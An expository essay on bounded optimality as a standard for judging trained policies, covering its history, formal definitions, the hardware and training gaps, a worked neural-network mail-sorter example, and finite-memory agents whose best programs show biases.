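# Bounded optimality as the standard for judging trained policies

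## What bounded optimality means and what it replaces

Bounded optimality is a standard for judging how well an agent acts, given the machine it runs on. An agent meets the standard if no other program its machine could run would score better, on average, in the situations it will face. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s as an alternative to a much older standard from economics and philosophy, under which a rational agent always takes the action with the best expected result. No computer or brain can meet the older standard except on very simple problems, because working out the best action takes too much time and memory. Bounded optimality replaces it with a standard that at least one program is certain to meet.

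### The vocabulary, with a route planner

Suppose a navigation app has to choose a route for a driver approaching a fork. The motorway takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 50 if there is a jam, and the chance of a jam is one in four. The back road always takes 30. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If only time matters, the motorway has the higher expected utility, because it takes 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 50 = 27.5 minutes on average, 2.5 minutes less than the back road.

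The phone, with its processor and memory, is the machine. The program is everything that can vary while the phone stays the same, which here means the app's code and stored maps. Running the program on the phone produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what the app has observed so far (position, speed, traffic reports) into an action, such as announcing a left turn or staying silent. The task environment consists of the trips drivers may make, the probability of each trip, and the utility function the app's designer uses to score the results. For a neural network, the machine is usually the network's shape plus the computation it may use for each decision, and the program is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

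Now suppose that one version of the app takes forty seconds to compare every possible route, but the driver will reach the fork in ten. The ideal instruction comes after the driver has passed it. A cruder version that checks three routes in two seconds gets people home sooner. An essay on the website Edge gives a starker example, in which a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

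### Four standards

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) compares four properties that AI researchers might aim to give their systems.

Perfect rationality means taking, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has observed. It does not require omniscience, so a driver who takes the motorway and runs into an unexpected jam has still chosen rationally. The definition leaves out the time that choosing takes, so Russell and Subramanian hold that perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. One can write a program that follows every line of play to the end of the game and then picks the best move, but tournament games are timed, and the program would lose on time before it finished calculating.

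Calculative rationality is a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been right when it started to think. Programs with this property exist, and most of the AI theory of the time was about them. A calculatively rational chess program will find the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. So a program can satisfy the definition and still be useless, because it can't find the right move before time runs out.

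Metalevel rationality takes into account the resources that thinking uses. The agent reasons at two levels. At the object level, it reasons about the world (in chess, it examines positions), and at the metalevel, it chooses which computations to do and when to stop. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of computations and resulting action. This standard fails for the same reason as perfect rationality. Finding the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and the definition doesn't count it. If it did, the agent would need a further level to manage the metalevel. Eric Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, conceded in a footnote that designers will have to cap metalevel effort by experience or rule of thumb, since otherwise the analysis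 regresses without end. Such caps often work well. Chess programs, for example, have long used simple rules to limit how far they look ahead. But the definition of metalevel rationality doesn't show that any particular cap is the right one.

Bounded optimality optimizes the program that generates actions and computations, rather than optimizing them one at a time. Russell and Subramanian's reason is that "it is over programs that designers have control." The program need not have two levels or any other particular internal structure. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) contrasts metareasoning, which stipulates an architecture divided into an object level and a metalevel, with bounded optimality, which considers whole programs for a given device.

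Bounded optimality stops the regress because a designer or a training process compares the programs in advance, so the agent never has to establish that its own program is the best one. Each program's score already reflects all the time it spends deliberating, including time spent deliberating about deliberation. This also explains how a rational agent could be justified in following a second-rate line of thought on a single decision, even when a better one would fit in the same number of seconds. The program is judged over all the positions the agent will ever face, and a quick, slightly sloppy procedure may beat its rivals across them.

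### The definitions in symbols

Russell and Subramanian call a policy an agent function. It is a mapping *f* from everything observed so far to an action at the present time step. Doing nothing counts as an action, so a program that is still thinking is, as far as *f* is concerned, doing nothing. An environment *E* has a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how the agent's action changes the state, and a rule for how much of the state the agent observes. Let *f* loose in *E* and a history of states results. The utility function *U* gives that history a number, and this number is the value *V(f, E)*. A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will meet can attach a probability *p(E)* to each one in a set **E** and take the average:

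$$V(f,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,V(f,E)$$

The perfectly rational agent has the function

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{f}\,V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

that is, the function with the highest value among all functions from observations to actions. No machine appears anywhere in the formula.

Now let *M* be a machine. At each time step *M* takes a program *l*, the present contents of its memory and the latest observation, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns new memory contents and an action. The program *l* running on *M* therefore produces one particular policy, *Agent(l, M)*, and the value *V(l, M, E)* is the value of that policy. Write $\mathcal{L}_M$ for the set of all programs that *M* can run. The bounded-optimal program is

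$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

or in words, the program with the highest average score among those that this machine can run.

The policies that some program on *M* produces form the feasible set:

$$\mathit{Feasible}(M)=\{f \mid \exists\, l\in\mathcal{L}_M,\ f=\mathit{Agent}(l,M)\}$$

Feasibility is a much narrower notion than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, but it is feasible on *M* only if a program on *M* returns that output when it is due. The best move in any chess position is computable given unlimited time, but playing it every time on a desktop machine under a tournament clock is not feasible. In most interesting environments, *f*<sub>opt</sub> is outside the feasible set, so no program on *M* can meet a standard that requires an agent to implement it.

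By contrast, *l*<sub>opt</sub> always exists when the machine is finite. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so the memory can hold at most 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. Because this set is finite, one program in it, or a group of equals, has the best expected result. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) explained that he had been looking for a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution.

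Having a solution is a long way from having the solution in hand. Russell and Subramanian remarked that they were not yet ready to announce the best chess program for the 8-megabyte machine, and nobody has announced it since. One might object that they only moved the impossible calculation from the agent to its designer. There is something in this. The standard gives no recipe for finding the best program, and for large machines nobody can search the whole set. What it does give is a fair benchmark. For any actual program *l*, the distance from perfect rationality splits in two:

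$$V(f_{\mathrm{opt}})-V(l)=\big[V(f_{\mathrm{opt}})-V(l_{\mathrm{opt}})\big]+\big[V(l_{\mathrm{opt}})-V(l)\big]$$

All values here are for the same **E**, with the programs running on *M*. The left-hand bracket is the hardware gap, the value lost because the best program for the machine falls short of perfect rationality. The right-hand bracket is the training gap, the value lost because training, or a human programmer, did not find that best program. Neither gap can be negative. Someone who compares a system only with perfect rationality sees the sum of the two gaps, and may blame training for losses caused by the hardware.

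How much of the gap is due to hardware and how much to training depends on where one draws the line between machine and program. If the machine is a network with a fixed architecture, only its weights can vary, so they are compared only with other weights for that architecture. If the machine is the chip underneath, the comparison includes every other network or algorithm the chip can run, and some of the hardware gap becomes part of the training gap. Either choice is legitimate, but a claim that a system is close to bounded-optimal means little until its author has specified the machine and the environment.

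The utility function *U* belongs to the designer and defines the problem the designer has to solve. Russell and Subramanian allow that some agents may contain an explicit representation of it, but add that "this is by no means required." The best route planner for a very slow phone might be a long table of junctions and turnings, with no estimates of travel time. Similarly, a trained network may earn a high reward without representing reward in its weights. Bounded optimality is a claim about results, so it leaves open whether the program plans, has goals, or computes a utility at all.

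### Where the idea came from

The complaint behind bounded optimality is older than its definition. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* opens with this passage. Simon soon named the programme bounded rationality. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means setting a threshold for what is good enough and going through the options until one reaches it. Russell and Subramanian respected the work but thought it incomplete as a guide to design, because although the best threshold could be calculated for some problems, the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

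The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour itself takes time and effort. In 1971 he distinguished ordinary or "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximizes expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian read type II as metalevel rationality, since Good seemed to be looking for the right deliberation for each decision, but they admit that he may have meant something broader. The two ideas are equivalent if an agent's designer considers only one decision in one situation.

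Russell and Subramanian write that the intuitive notion of bounded optimality seems to have become current among AI researchers in the mid-1980s. In 1987, Horvitz used the term for systems that select the available inference strategy with the greatest value for the problem at hand, after accounting for the resources that inference uses. Russell and Eric Wefald came closer to the current meaning in 1991, when they called an agent bounded-optimal if its program solves the constrained optimization problem presented by its architecture. Russell and Subramanian then gave the exact definitions above. They also proved that one can construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines in a broad class of tasks where time matters, and illustrated the results with a model of an automated mail sorter.

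Researchers in other fields were developing similar ideas. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other. If the game is repeated a known number of times, players with unlimited computation have only one equilibrium, constant betrayal. Neyman showed in 1985 that a largely cooperative equilibrium appears if the players are simple automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a bounded-optimality result in which the limit is on memory rather than speed. They also saw a similar idea in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used a philosophy department's PhD admissions to illustrate the search for a workable decision procedure and concluded that the best one might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

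Cognitive scientists took up the idea to explain human behavior. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) developed it as computational rationality, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020) as resource rationality. Tom Griffiths, in *Humans*, describes resource rationality as closely related to Russell's bounded optimality. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, summarize the central quantity in resource rationality, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in a decision from a piece of thinking, minus a penalty for the resources the thinking uses. On this approach, a human error may come from a mind that uses its limited resources well. Russell has noted that many researchers now reinterpret human irrationality this way, but he cautions that one can show that mistakes follow from a well-designed program "if you make enough assumptions." An analyst who can choose the machine and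 the environment after seeing a mistake can justify almost any mistake.

### Coherence and the money pump

Perfect rationality usually arrives in company with coherence, and the two need separating. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs are consistent enough for one utility function and one set of probabilities to describe them. The classic result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, from 1944. It concerns preferences between prospects, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out the conditions in three axioms:

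- Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, it ranks P at least as high as R. The second half of this is transitivity.
- The Archimedean axiom: if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both P and Q does not reverse the ranking between them.

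If an agent's preferences satisfy all of these, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks prospects by the sum of each outcome's probability times its *u*. The agent then behaves as an expected-utility maximizer, regardless of how it makes its choices.

The traditional argument for why an agent should care about the axioms is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent for any swap they like. They start with tea. A trader offers cocoa for the tea and a cent, then coffee for the cocoa and a cent, then tea for the coffee and a cent. The customer accepts each trade and ends up with tea again, three cents poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the customer's money runs out.

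The money pump shows that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money, but how much depends on who is offering trades. If traders who would exploit the cycle are rare in the task environment, and checking every preference against every other uses time the agent needs elsewhere, the best program for the machine may leave the cycle in place. In a market full of such traders, the best program for the same machine may use the computation to remove it. The psychologist Amos Tversky made the general point in 1969, in a passage that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces. He wrote that a method that violates transitivity "may prove superior" once the effort of evaluating options and the errors of judgment are taken into account. A foraging animal's choices over time can also look intransitive because the options in front of it carry information about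 what food will turn up next, and the pattern may maximize its food intake.

The axioms of probability require an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that this would produce a paradox, though he could not prove it. Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it scores the bettor's program by what it wins minus what it spends, and does not require the bettor to have coherent beliefs about calculations it hasn't done.

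A coherent agent can therefore score very badly, because it may pursue a utility function quite unlike its designer's. It is also possible for a bounded-optimal agent to be incoherent in some ways, if removing the incoherence would lower its overall score.

### Stored answers and fresh search

Machines with limited computing power can reduce the work of making a decision by doing much of it beforehand, which matters a great deal for neural networks. Amortized decision-making means answering in one quick pass from what the agent learned in training. Search means examining possible future actions and their results at the moment of decision. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead is searching, while a network that picks a move in one pass from the current position is amortizing. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large cost over many later uses. Here, the computation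 used in training is spread over many later decisions. Many systems combine the two by using a learned judgment to guide the search.

In 1987 Horvitz illustrated the trade-off with an intensive-care system that must estimate the probability of some condition in a patient with breathing trouble before recommending an expensive treatment. One method, random simulation, gives an estimate that keeps getting more precise. The value of that precision, multiplied by a factor that falls as the patient waits, rises to a peak and then declines. The system should act at the peak, even though more computation would still improve the estimate. A rougher method, which considers only the most important dependencies in the medical model, improves faster early on and more slowly later. Simulation is better when the patient is stable, but the rougher method is better when the patient suddenly runs short of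 oxygen, because delay then does more harm. A third option, a stored default rule, is available almost at once but does not improve with further computation. Horvitz's curves are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that no single method is best under every time limit. He thought stored advice most useful where an action is important, comes up often or cannot wait, and noted that the balance between storing and computing also depends on the price of memory.

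Bounded optimality applies the same standard to stored policies and searching programs. If a stored policy outscores every searching program that the machine can run, it is the rational design for that machine, even if it barely resembles deliberation. But it performs worse in unfamiliar situations, where training has provided no good answer and the machine may have no spare computation to work one out.

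### Questions for a trained policy

The training gap is the difference in score between a policy and the best program for its machine. Proofs of its exact size are rare, but it can often be bounded. If a better program for the same machine is known, the gap is at least that program's score minus the policy's. The gap is at most the score of perfect rationality minus the policy's, which gives an upper bound when the score of perfect rationality can be calculated.

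A policy's departure from ideal rationality is licensed if the best program for the machine would show it too. For example, a route planner has a licensed fault if it overlooks a shortcut that no program on that phone could have checked in time. It has a training fault if it keeps sending drivers to a closed bridge when different stored data of the same size would have avoided the mistake. The two faults can look much alike to a driver, so telling them apart requires evidence about what else the machine could have run, not just a list of errors. The machine and the environment must be specified before anyone inspects the errors.

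A well-known argument for AI risk is that capable AI systems will tend to become coherent, because incoherence makes them less effective, and that a coherent maximizer of the wrong utility function is dangerous. If the best programs for real machines are sometimes incoherent, the first step of that argument needs qualifying. How much depends on whether the incoherence persists as machines grow and training improves, and whether it affects the decisions where a maximizer would do harm.

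## A mail sorter built from neural networks

Russell and Subramanian chose a simple job so that they could prove a program was the best its machine could run. An automated mail sorter scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives after an unpredictable interval, and the sorter jams if it hasn't dealt with the current letter by then. The task is episodic, which means that a mistake on one letter has no effect on the next. This makes proofs much easier, because a program that does better on the average letter also does better over the whole day.

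Sackinger, Boser and colleagues had already reported such hardware in *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (1992). Their chip ran a network of 136,000 connections, processed 1,000 characters a second, and had about the same 5% error rate as a full-precision simulation. The existing sorter used a single network, and Russell and Subramanian asked whether several networks of different sizes, run one after another on the same image, would do better.

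In the model, each network is a black box with a run time *t* and a quality *q*, the expected utility of acting on its answer. A program is a fixed list of networks to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine acts on the answer of the highest-quality network that has finished. Memory limits the size of each network but not how many the machine can hold, an assumption that favors long lists.

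### Three kinds of time pressure

Suppose the sorter has three networks. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The best program depends on how time affects the score.

With a fixed deadline, an answer is worth the same at any point before a known time and is useless afterwards. The best program runs only the most accurate network that finishes in time, which is the 5-second network for a 6-second deadline and the 7-second network for an 8-second deadline. Running a faster network first gains nothing, because no answer is needed before the deadline.

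With a fixed cost of time, each second lowers a program's value by the same amount *c*, as when a taxi is waiting. The best program is the single network with the highest *q* − *ct*. If *c* is 0.05 per second, the three networks have values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the 7-second network is best.

With a random deadline, the designer knows only the probability that time will run out at each moment. Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces the deadline and that the machine can respond at once with its best answer so far. In the mail sorter, the signal is the arrival of the next letter. They set aside the harder case without a signal. A random deadline is the only one of these conditions under which a list of several networks can beat any one network alone, because the machine can use a fast network's answer if time runs out while a slower one is still running.

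### The example worked through

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the sorter runs all three networks from fastest to slowest. The 2-second network finishes at 2 seconds and the 5-second network at 7 seconds. The 7-second network would need until 14 seconds, so it never finishes. The deadline has a 0.2 probability of falling before any network finishes, a 0.5 probability of falling while the best answer has quality 0.2, and a 0.3 probability of falling while the best answer has quality 0.5. The program is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

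The same calculation for every list that runs from lower to higher quality gives:

| Networks run, in order | Finishing times before 10 s | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5 s | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7 s | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2 s, 5 s | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 2 s, 7 s | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 5 s, 7 s | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
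| 2 s, 5 s, 7 s | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Four programs tie for best. The 5-second network alone and the 2-second network followed by the 5-second one tie only by coincidence. Running the 2-second network first gains 0.2 whenever the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, or 0.06 on average. It also delays the better answer from 5 seconds to 7, which loses 0.3 whenever the deadline falls between those times, also 0.06 on average.

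The most accurate network is a poor choice by itself because it usually runs out of time. A designer who installed it alone would score 0.04 less than the same machine could achieve, and this loss is part of the training gap. The hardware gap is much larger, since an agent that could give the 7-second network's answer instantly would score 0.7, which means at least 0.45 is lost to the machine's speed. The sorter also makes a licensed departure if it runs the 2-second network first and the next letter arrives after 3 seconds. It then acts on an answer of quality 0.2, although it has a much better network in memory.

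With three networks, one can check the lists by hand. With 40 there are about a trillion lists, even after Russell and Subramanian's proof that some best list always runs in order of increasing quality. They avoid checking each one by building up the best list in stages. Let *S(i, t)* be the highest value of any list that ends with network *i* finishing at time *t*. Then

$$S(i,t)=\max_{k<i}\big[S(k,\,t-t_i)+(q_i-q_k)(1-P_d(t))\big]$$

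where *P<sub>d</sub>(t)* is the probability that the deadline has come by time *t*. The formula adds network *i* to the best shorter list and credits it with the improvement in quality, multiplied by the chance that there is still time to use it. In the example, the 2-second network earns 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the 5-second network then adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the total is 0.25 again. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of networks times their total run time, so for 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 it is about a million.

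The result is provably the best list that can be made from the supplied networks, but it may be far from the best program the chip could run. For example, the comparison excludes programs that let a slow network reuse a fast one's work.

### The simulation

To see how much a list could gain, Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 networks whose run times went from 1 to 40 seconds in one-second steps. They assumed that a network that runs for *t* seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>, which is 59% after 1 second, 83% after 2 and over 99% after 6. A letter in the right bin scored 1 and a letter in the wrong bin scored 0. The sorter could also send a letter to a reject bin, which took no time and prevented jams.

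They compared the best list with three designs that each used one network: the best single network and two chosen by rules of thumb, one that would finish before the next letter 50% of the time and one that would finish 90% of the time. The best list and the best single network both earned the most per second at about six letters a minute, where the list was about 7% ahead. The 50% rule matched the best single network when letters came 2 seconds apart or less, but was far worse when they came more than 5 seconds apart. The 90% rule did badly at intervals of 3 seconds or less and caught up at longer ones.

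Since the list and the single network ran on the same machine, the entire 7% is due to the training gap. The figure depends on an accuracy curve the authors assumed, and their time scale was arbitrary. At 1,000 characters a second, the real chip could have read a five-digit postcode in about 5 milliseconds.

A further experiment gives a better reason to expect the advantage elsewhere. Russell and Subramanian kept the average interval between letters at 20 seconds and varied the spread of the intervals. As the spread grew, the list's performance barely changed, while the best single network fell further behind. This fits the theory, because with no spread the random deadline becomes fixed, and a single network is then optimal.

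### Theorem 7: when the networks have to be learned

So far the designer has known every network's quality in advance. Theorem 7 covers a designer who must learn both the networks and their qualities from examples. For each possible run time, a learning algorithm picks one network from a finite class. Two things can go wrong. The network it picks may be worse than the best one in its class, by at most ε, and the estimate of its quality may be off, by at most ε<sub>q</sub>. The designer then feeds the learned networks and their estimated qualities into the list-building method above. The theorem puts an upper limit on the training gap of the resulting program *l*:

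$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}})-V(l)\le\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$$

By the theorem, the chance that the limit fails is below *m*(δ + δ<sub>q</sub>), where *m* is the number of networks in the best program, δ is the chance that a learned network fails to stay within its limit, and δ<sub>q</sub> is the chance that an estimate fails to stay within its limit.

The first step of the proof replaces each network in the best possible list with the learned network of the same run time. This lowers the list's value by at most ε, because the value is a weighted average of the networks' qualities. The second step accounts for the list-building method using only estimates. The method may choose a worse list if it overestimates that list and underestimates the better one. If ε<sub>q</sub> is 0.01, for example, a list worth 0.231 may appear to be worth 0.241, while a list worth 0.250 appears to be worth 0.240. The method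 then picks the worse list, which lowers the value by 0.019. The loss from such errors is never more than twice ε<sub>q</sub>.

The stated chance of failure looks slightly too low. The method chooses among all the learned networks, so all their quality estimates need to be accurate, not just *m* of them. Correcting this raises the stated chance of failure but leaves the limit on the loss unchanged.

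Half of the theorem still holds for a large network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone can estimate a network's quality, whatever its size, by testing it on fresh examples. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,000 letters are enough to measure its accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But testing the network does not reveal ε, which compares it with the best network of the same size, because nobody knows how good the best one is.

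Russell and Subramanian took their guarantee for ε from work on agnostic learning, in which the learner only has to come close to the best program in its class, even if that program is imperfect. Such guarantees exist for some small classes of programs. But *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) gave strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do this even for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "A and B and not C." Progress since then has been slow. *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2025) gave a faster method for the equivalent problem with "or" in place of "and," but its running time still grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of variables, which eventually grows faster than any polynomial.

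A large network can represent all of these rules and many more. The hardness results apply to the worst case and to every learning algorithm, so they don't show that gradient descent does badly on handwriting, where it often does very well. But they do mean that a designer can't get a small ε just by citing a general result about learning. The theorem's division of the problem into run times doesn't help either. If the whole program is one large network, nearly all the training gap is inside ε, and the theorem gives no way to calculate ε.

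The theorem also requires a stationary environment, in which letters keep arriving independently from the same distribution. Suppose customers notice that the sorter rejects their handwriting and start printing their addresses. The sorter's behaviour has then changed the mail it receives, and its old quality estimates no longer apply. Russell and Subramanian called the stationarity requirement too restrictive, because an agent that learns may affect the episodes it meets later. This problem arises constantly for networks trained by reinforcement learning, since their actions influence what they observe next.

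### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality is also sensitive to small details of the machine. In the worked example, the 5-second network alone is one of the best programs. On a machine twice as fast, it would score 0.375 while the 7-second network alone would score 0.455, so a designer who had proved the 5-second program optimal would have to start again after a hardware upgrade.

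Computer scientists have long dealt with a similar problem in the study of algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian's equivalent is asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* has this property on a machine *M* if there is some fixed number *k* such that, for every rival program *l′*,

$$V(l,kM,\mathbf{E})\ge V(l',M,\mathbf{E})$$

where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, or given *k* times the memory. This is the version for average scores. A worst-case version compares the lowest scores in environments of each level of complexity, and it also ignores poor results in environments below some fixed level.

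The looser standard makes it possible to build one program for every kind of time pressure. The program runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, and keeps doubling the deadline. With the three networks above, it runs the 2-second network twice and then the 7-second network. On a machine four times faster than the original, the three runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds, and the program scores about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine.

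Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues explain where the factor of four comes from in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002). The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. If the runs last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and the interruption comes just before 15 seconds have passed, the longest completed run is the 4-second one, and almost three-quarters of the time is wasted. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest completed run approaches four as the runs get longer, but never exceeds it. A 1999 proof established that no other schedule on one processor has a better worst case. With two processors, the worst-case ratio falls to about 2.6.

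The universal program still needs a stopping condition. A signal is enough when the deadline is random, but if every second of delay reduces utility, the designer must supply a target quality suited to that loss.

A factor of four is a large allowance. On the original machine, the universal program finishes the 7-second network after 11 seconds, which is too late, so it scores only 0.16. It is still asymptotically bounded-optimal. So is the 7-second network alone, which needs a machine only 9% faster to reach 0.25. Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with such a program unless *k* were enormous, but the definition sets no limit on *k*.

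The standard still counts some faults that more hardware would not fix. Used alone, the 2-second network can never score above 0.2, however fast the machine, because its answers don't improve when they come sooner, so it fails even the looser test. A network also fails that test if its weights make it misread sevens as ones when better weights of the same size would not, since a faster chip only produces the same misreading sooner.

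## Limited agents whose best program is biased or inconsistent

The mail sorter departed from ideal rationality only by acting on a poor answer when a better one wasn't ready. Psychologists have found stranger departures in people, who cling to first impressions, change which of two options they prefer when a third appears, and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best program for a limited machine can have the first two faults, and there is some evidence that it can have the third.

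### A coin and three memory states

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, with both biases equally likely at the start. An agent watches repeated flips and must guess the bias after each one. Its memory has three states, and the current state is all it knows about past flips. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out how well the best agent of this kind can do in the long run, for any number of memory states.

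With unlimited memory the problem is easy. The agent counts heads and tails, and its error rate falls towards zero.

With three states, a natural program is an up-down counter. Heads moves the agent up a state and tails moves it down, except that heads in state 3 and tails in state 1 leave it where it is. The agent guesses the 70% coin in state 3 and the 30% coin in state 1, and guesses at random in state 2.

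To find how often this program is wrong, suppose the coin really is the 70% one, and let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the shares of time the agent spends in each state in the long run (the stationary distribution). The agent can't step from state 1 to state 2 twice without stepping back in between, so the two kinds of step must be equally common. The same goes for states 2 and 3. Therefore

$$0.7\,\pi_1=0.3\,\pi_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\,\pi_2=0.3\,\pi_3$$

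which gives π₁ : π₂ : π₃ = 9 : 21 : 49. Out of every 79 guesses, the agent makes 9 in state 1, where it is always wrong, and 21 in state 2, where it is wrong half the time. Its error rate is (9 + 10.5)/79, or 24.7%. By symmetry, the rate is the same for the 30% coin.

Now make the agent stubborn. In an end state, it responds to a contrary flip with probability γ and otherwise ignores it. The steps between states still have to balance, so

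$$0.7\,\gamma\,\pi_1=0.3\,\pi_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\,\pi_2=0.3\,\gamma\,\pi_3$$

and the shares become 9 : 21γ : 49. The error rate is then

$$\frac{9+10.5\,\gamma}{58+21\,\gamma}$$

| Share of contrary flips that move the agent out of an end state (γ) | Time in the wrong end state | Time in the middle | Time in the right end state | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain counter) | 11.4% | 26.6% | 62.0% | 24.7% |
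| 0.1 | 15.0% | 3.5% | 81.5% | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.5% | 0.4% | 84.2% | 15.6% |
| approaching 0 | 15.5% | 0% | 84.5% | 15.5% |

Ignoring nine-tenths of the contrary evidence removes about a third of the errors, because a stubborn agent spends less time in the middle state, where it is right only half the time. In an end state it is right 84.5% of the time however stubborn it is, since the ratio of time in the right end state to time in the wrong one is 49 to 9 for every γ.

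But if the agent never leaves an end state, the first flip settles its guess forever, and it is wrong 30% of the time. The error rate falls towards 15.5% as γ shrinks but jumps to 30% when γ reaches zero, so there is no best value of γ. Hellman and Cover found that such problems generally have no optimal rule. The rules that come close to the limit use randomness to decide when to change state. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a finite machine always has a best program. That result assumed a finite set of programs, which a chip that stored γ in eight bits would have, but here γ can be any number between 0 and 1.

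For *m* states and a coin that favors one side with probability *p* and the other with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, Hellman and Cover's formula gives a lowest possible error rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+(p/q)^{m-1}}$$

when both coins are equally likely at the start. Each step along the row of states multiplies the odds by *p*/*q*, and there are *m* − 1 steps from one end to the other. For the 70/30 coin, the limit is 30% with two states, 15.5% with three, 7.3% with four and 3.3% with five.

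Perfect rationality has a long-run error rate of zero, so the three-state machine's hardware gap is 15.5 percentage points. The plain counter has a training gap of another 9.2 points, although it looks like the more reasonable program. It treats every flip alike, whereas the better program has a 73% chance of staying in the same state through three contrary flips in a row. The better program may also respond differently to the same flip in the same state on different occasions. Bounded optimality permits both of these departures from perfect rationality here.

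Whether an agent needs to randomize depends on whether its machine has memory to spare. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic program of that size does barely better than guessing, while a randomized program with two states is almost always right. However, Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory lets a deterministic program beat the best randomized program of the original size, whatever that size is.

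A clock would matter even more. If the agent may change its rule over time, four states are enough to drive the error rate to zero, but tracking the time takes memory that grows without limit. Describing a machine as having three memory states is therefore incomplete without saying whether it has a clock and a source of random numbers.

### Biases that a small memory produces

In the long-run problem, the agent keeps guessing forever. Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, instead studied an agent that makes only one decision. After each signal, there is a small fixed chance that the process ends and the agent must decide.

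The more flips the agent expects, the less readily it should respond to contrary evidence. Suppose the three-state agent starts in the middle and is scored on its guess when the flipping stops. Among programs that differ only in γ, the best one leaves an end state on about 36% of contrary flips if it expects 10 flips on average, 13% if it expects 100, and 4% if it expects 1,000. The error rates are 25.9%, 19.0% and 16.6%, respectively. An agent that rarely leaves an end state may not get the chance to correct an early mistake unless many flips remain.

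Wilson proved that with three or more states and a long expected sequence of signals, an agent running the optimal program moves one step with every signal in the middle states and ignores nearly all signals in the end states. Several well-known biases follow from this.

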